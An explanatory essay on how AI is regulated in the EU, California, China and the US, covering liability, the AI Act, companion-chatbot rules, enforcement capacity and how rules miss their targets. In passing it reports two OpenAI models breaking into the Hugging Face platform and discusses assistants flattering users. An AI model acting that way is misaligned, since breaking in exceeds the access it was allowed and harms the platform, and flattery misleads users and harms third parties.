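The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes it easier for victims to win compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so victims don't have to prove that the developer was negligent. A court can also presume a defect if the technical evidence is too complex for the victim to prove one. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damaged property and lost data, but it doesn't cover the harm to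 a community when a model gets its history wrong.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed the last tool in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They doubt that governments have the expertise to write detailed rules for AI. A government would instead set the outcomes it wanted and license private companies as regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licences of those that failed to achieve the outcomes.

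Developers would prefer a lenient regulator. If a strict one costs a developer $3 million a year and a lenient one costs $1 million, the lenient one will win the business unless the government catches it. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled ways of paying regulators that compete for developers' business. Paying regulators only for each unsafe developer they catch works badly, because developers adapt to how closely regulators look, which leaves regulators little reason to improve their methods. The researchers recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found.

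The scheme also needs outcomes that a government can measure. A government could limit how often an assistant sides with users whom independent judges consider to be in the wrong, but it would struggle to set a similar limit for disrespect towards an oral history.

### What four sets of rules say

| Rules | Whom they bind | Main sanction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Developers and operators whose systems reach the EU market | Fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and 3% for most other breaches | Partly in force |
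| California's SB 243 (2025) | Operators of companion chatbots | Lawsuits by people whom a violation injures | In force since January 2026 |
| China's rules on generative AI (2023) and human-like AI (2026) | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Orders to stop the service, and small fines | Both in force |
| US order on ideological neutrality (2025) | Federal agencies and the developers that sell to them | Loss of the contract | In force through purchasing guidance |

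The EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the ban covers only systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must also materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can fall on someone other than the user, so the ban covers externalities. It applies even if nobody intended to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. But the ban probably doesn't cover ordinary flattery, because each quarrel that flattery prolongs does only modest harm.

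For general-purpose models, the Act relies mostly on disclosure. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires developers to document how they trained and tested a model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. According to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. The training summary could show that a model learned from almost no Romansh, but Article 53 does not require the developer to add any.

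The Act comes closest to requiring cultural knowledge in its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use in hiring. Their training data must suit the place and social setting where people will use them. This duty would require Ted, whose résumé screener copied past bias, to examine his data before release. It was due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

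A high-risk system already on sale when the duties start is exempt from them until its developer significantly changes the design. Suppose compliance would cost Ted $2 million and redesigning the screener to make it fairer would cost $500,000. If he redesigns it, he must pay for both, a total of $2.5 million, so he may leave it as it is. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

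The Digital Omnibus also added a ban that does apply to how systems are designed. Since 2 December 2026, developers may not release AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to make such material, as well as any system that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards could include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report* uses such material as its example of harm to someone who is neither the buyer nor the seller.

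For wider public values, the Act relies on voluntary codes of conduct, which developers can ignore without breaking the law. *Article 95 codes of conduct for voluntary application of specific requirements* requires the EU's AI Office and national governments to encourage developers of systems that aren't high-risk to adopt some of the high-risk requirements. The codes can also cover inclusive design and the participation of the people a system affects, which is roughly what value sensitive design recommends.

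### Companion chatbots in California and China

California's SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must say that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it is human, and must publish a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

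Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal costs. That gives people a reason to sue over losses that would otherwise be too small to pursue. But they can sue only over breaches of the law's specific duties, none of which forbids flattery. An early draft would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage people to use a chatbot more. Legislators removed this clause, which was the part of the bill aimed most directly at the commercial incentive.

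China's 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold core socialist values, which officially include freedom, equality, justice and patriotism. The rules also require developers to prevent discrimination when they choose data and train models.

Under a technical standard issued in 2024, developers must reject a source of training text if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought not to answer, and no more than 5% of a second set on subjects such as Chinese culture, customs and history. A developer therefore has to train a model that discusses China in an acceptable way, rather than one that avoids the subject.

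IAPP's *China's new AI rules* notes that these early rules gave only limited guidance on AI companions. The rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 provide the missing guidance, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them article by article. The new rules apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not to work assistants or customer service.

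Providers may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or damage users' real relationships. This is the only one of the four sets of rules that comes close to banning sycophancy, and it addresses the harm to the other person in a quarrel. The rules also apply to design. Training data must comply with core socialist values and should become more diverse, and providers must assess a service's safety and report to the authorities before launching it.

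The maximum fine is RMB 200,000, or about $30,000, and applies only when a violation has endangered someone's life or health. A large company would hardly notice a fine that small, but the rules also allow its service to be shut down or removed from an app store, which would matter to it.

### Buying neutral AI in the United States

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Models should seek the truth and admit uncertainty. They should also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and their developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts.

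The order criticises an image generator for changing the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Most people would probably agree that a model shouldn't do that when asked for a historical picture. The order also calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology and uses it as the example of a dogma that models should not favour, but gives no example from the other side of American politics. A supplier therefore has more reason to worry about answers that sound favourable to diversity programmes than about answers that sound hostile to them.

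The order may not affect how models are designed. It lets suppliers be open about ideological judgements by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or test results. Suppose a federal contract is worth $50 million, retraining the model would cost $5 million, and writing separate instructions for federal users would cost $100,000. The developer would write the instructions and leave the model unchanged for other customers. The condition would affect those customers only if the developer found it simpler to sell one version.

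### Proposals in Congress

State laws such as California's may not last. *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) mentions laws in Tennessee and Oregon, and a March 2026 White House plan to replace the states' rules with a national policy. The plan would need Congress to act.

By contrast, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. None was law as of 4 December 2026.

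| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable when models act against third parties in unintended ways |

The SAFE AI draft's liability rule would help outsiders most directly, because it would let them bring claims against developers they had never dealt with. All three proposals mainly address dangerous models, so they would do little about neglected languages or the misuse of ceremonies.

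### Compliance on paper

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their practices. Uuk also summarises an open letter objecting that the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves, and calling on the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

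That capacity is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. The EU also depends on companies to report their own failures. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. 高雅 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, quotes a member of the European Parliament complaining that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

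Large fines can partly make up for weak inspection. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If ignoring a duty saves that developer €50 million, the fine is a deterrent as long as the developer thinks it has more than a one-in-12 chance of paying the full amount. It may well expect a lower chance, because the European Commission calls technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps fines for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

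The EU's disclosure duties, which began in August 2025, have not obviously made developers more open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on what they reveal about their models, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had made their criteria harder and nobody could yet fine a developer for disclosing too little. Repeating it after a year or two of enforcement would be a better test.

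Companies have also signed voluntary codes. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, joined the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content, according to 高雅. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives signatories a recognised way to show that they comply, but Meta declined to sign it in 2025. The Digital Omnibus says that such codes have "limited legal effect".

### Changes in what products do

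Regulation has changed AI products, sometimes within weeks. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, relying on an existing privacy law rather than a law about AI. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The authority then set conditions, including a way for people who had never used ChatGPT to object to the use of their data. OpenAI added an objection form and an age check, and restored the service at the end of April. Because OpenAI had little commercial reason to offer non-users anything, this is good evidence that a regulator can make a developer serve them.

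The effect of SB 243 is harder to isolate. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced on 29 October 2025 that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with these characters. California's governor had signed the law 16 days earlier, but it doesn't require such a ban. The company was also facing lawsuits from bereaved families and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, and the day before the announcement two senators had introduced a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots. The lawsuits seem at least as likely a cause as SB 243, so liability may deserve part of the credit.

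The clearest differences in behaviour come from China. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third of them, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. Chinese developers also train on text from an internet that the state censors, so China's AI rules may not explain the whole gap. But the Chinese models also gave more censored answers than the foreign models in English, which suggests the developers deliberately restricted them.

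Such restrictions can be shallow. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. Perplexity did not need to repeat pre-training, so the model probably already contained much of the censored history. Anyone with a model's weights can thus reverse changes in behaviour that a government makes the developer introduce late in training.

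At least two platforms removed romantic companions on the day China's newer rules took effect. The restaurant owner who lost hers was an adult, although the rules prohibit virtual partners only for minors, according to Latham & Watkins. The platforms may have decided that they couldn't sell adults a devoted partner without inducing emotional dependence. No published study appears to compare the remaining companions before and after July, so it is unknown whether they now flatter people less.

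There is even less evidence of what the American order has changed. OpenAI published a test of political bias in October 2025, and Anthropic published one the following month. Both companies had worked on the problem before the order and want customers of every political persuasion, so they might have published these tests anyway. An evaluation of the order would need to compare the versions that federal agencies use with the versions sold to everyone else, and no such evaluation seems to exist.

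The same is true of the EU's manipulation ban. Testing whether assistants flatter or pressure people less in the EU than elsewhere would miss any improvement the ban caused in a model that is sold unchanged worldwide. Comparing successive versions of the model wouldn't isolate the ban's effect either, because developers change many other things between releases.

### How regulation can miss its target

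In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) argue that laws can fail in much the same way as AI systems. A rule can be a poor proxy for the value behind it, which they call regulatory mismatch. It can also serve one value at the expense of another, which they call value conflict.

One of their examples of mismatch is a proposal to restrict language models to prevent biological weapons. They found similar pointers on Wikipedia and suggest that controlling laboratories and materials might do more good. Models have become much more capable since 2024, so the example is dated, but lawmakers should still ask whether a rule would reduce the harm it targets.

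California, China and the EU all want chatbots labeled so that users know when they are talking to AI. Labels prevent one kind of deception, but in the sycophancy experiments, flattering replies swayed people just as much when they believed an AI system had written them. Labels alone are therefore unlikely to help others harmed by the flattery, such as the brother who is waiting for an apology.

Privacy and fairness can also conflict. To check whether a hiring system rejects members of an ethnic minority too often, a developer may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which privacy law restricts. The Digital Omnibus now lets more developers and operators use such data to find and correct bias, if no other data will do and they delete it afterwards. This makes bias easier to address, but the law doesn't oblige them to look for it, so a developer that gains nothing from fairness can still ignore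 it.

Some requirements are ahead of the technology. The EU requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text as well as images, but researchers dispute whether anyone can mark text reliably, according to Guha and colleagues. The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. Yet in August, OpenAI said it would add marks to text as standards matured, according to 高雅. If the marks turn out to be easy to remove, developers will have paid to comply with a rule that gives readers very little information.

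Rules can also protect large companies from small ones, because compliance is often a fixed cost. A $5 million compliance programme takes 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $5 billion and 25% for one that earns $20 million. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg measured an effect of this kind in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology companies, and the market for their services became 17% more concentrated. Websites' use of outside companies later recovered.

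The EU has tried to avoid this with simpler procedures and lower maximum fines for smaller companies. But a developer that serves a language with few speakers is likely to be small, and even modest paperwork could cost it more than its product earns. Licensing would probably be worse, since Guha and colleagues warn that it could entrench the leading developers. They suggest the US government start by collecting reports of harm and supervising outside auditors, so that it would also learn where stricter rules were worth their cost.

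Companies also try to influence the rules. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. The EU later delayed the high-risk duties for hiring systems by 16 months. The official explanation, that standards were missing, is credible because national governments were also late. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had named the contact points for enforcement that were due in August 2025, according to 高雅. Lobbying or slow administration can cause the same delay, and outsiders can't easily tell which one did.

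People who aren't customers have the same difficulty in politics as in the market. If a rule would cost five developers $10 million each and bring ten million people $10 of benefit each, the total benefit is twice the total cost. Yet each developer has good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly any of the people who would benefit have reason to write a letter over $10.

### When a government chooses the values

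Better enforcement would not solve every problem, because a government can enforce the wrong values effectively. A ruler can write a preference into law without making it a public value in Bozeman's sense.

China's rules include freedom, equality and justice among the values they promote. Few people would object to these, but the state decides what they require, and people who disagree can't safely say so. The rules also prohibit "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that challenge its own. Developers already have little commercial reason to supply history, and this prohibition makes them supply less, even to students who would gladly pay for it.

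The American order is much milder. It leaves the private market alone, and courts, journalists and voters can challenge it. But it too lets the people in power decide what counts as ideology, and a later president could keep the purchasing rules but name a different dogma. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue that developers can approximate neutrality but never fully achieve it. Whoever applies the test therefore has a good deal of discretion.

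Korinek and Balwit's partial ordering offers a rough way to judge such rules. A law is well justified if it enforces a preference that nearly everyone shares, such as not wanting strangers to make intimate images of them. The EU's new ban does this, and it protects people whom developers had little commercial reason to protect. A law on how a model should describe a revolution or a diversity programme is harder to justify by this standard because people disagree about the right description. On such questions, a government can do more good by paying for archives and tests that reflect several views than by choosing one.
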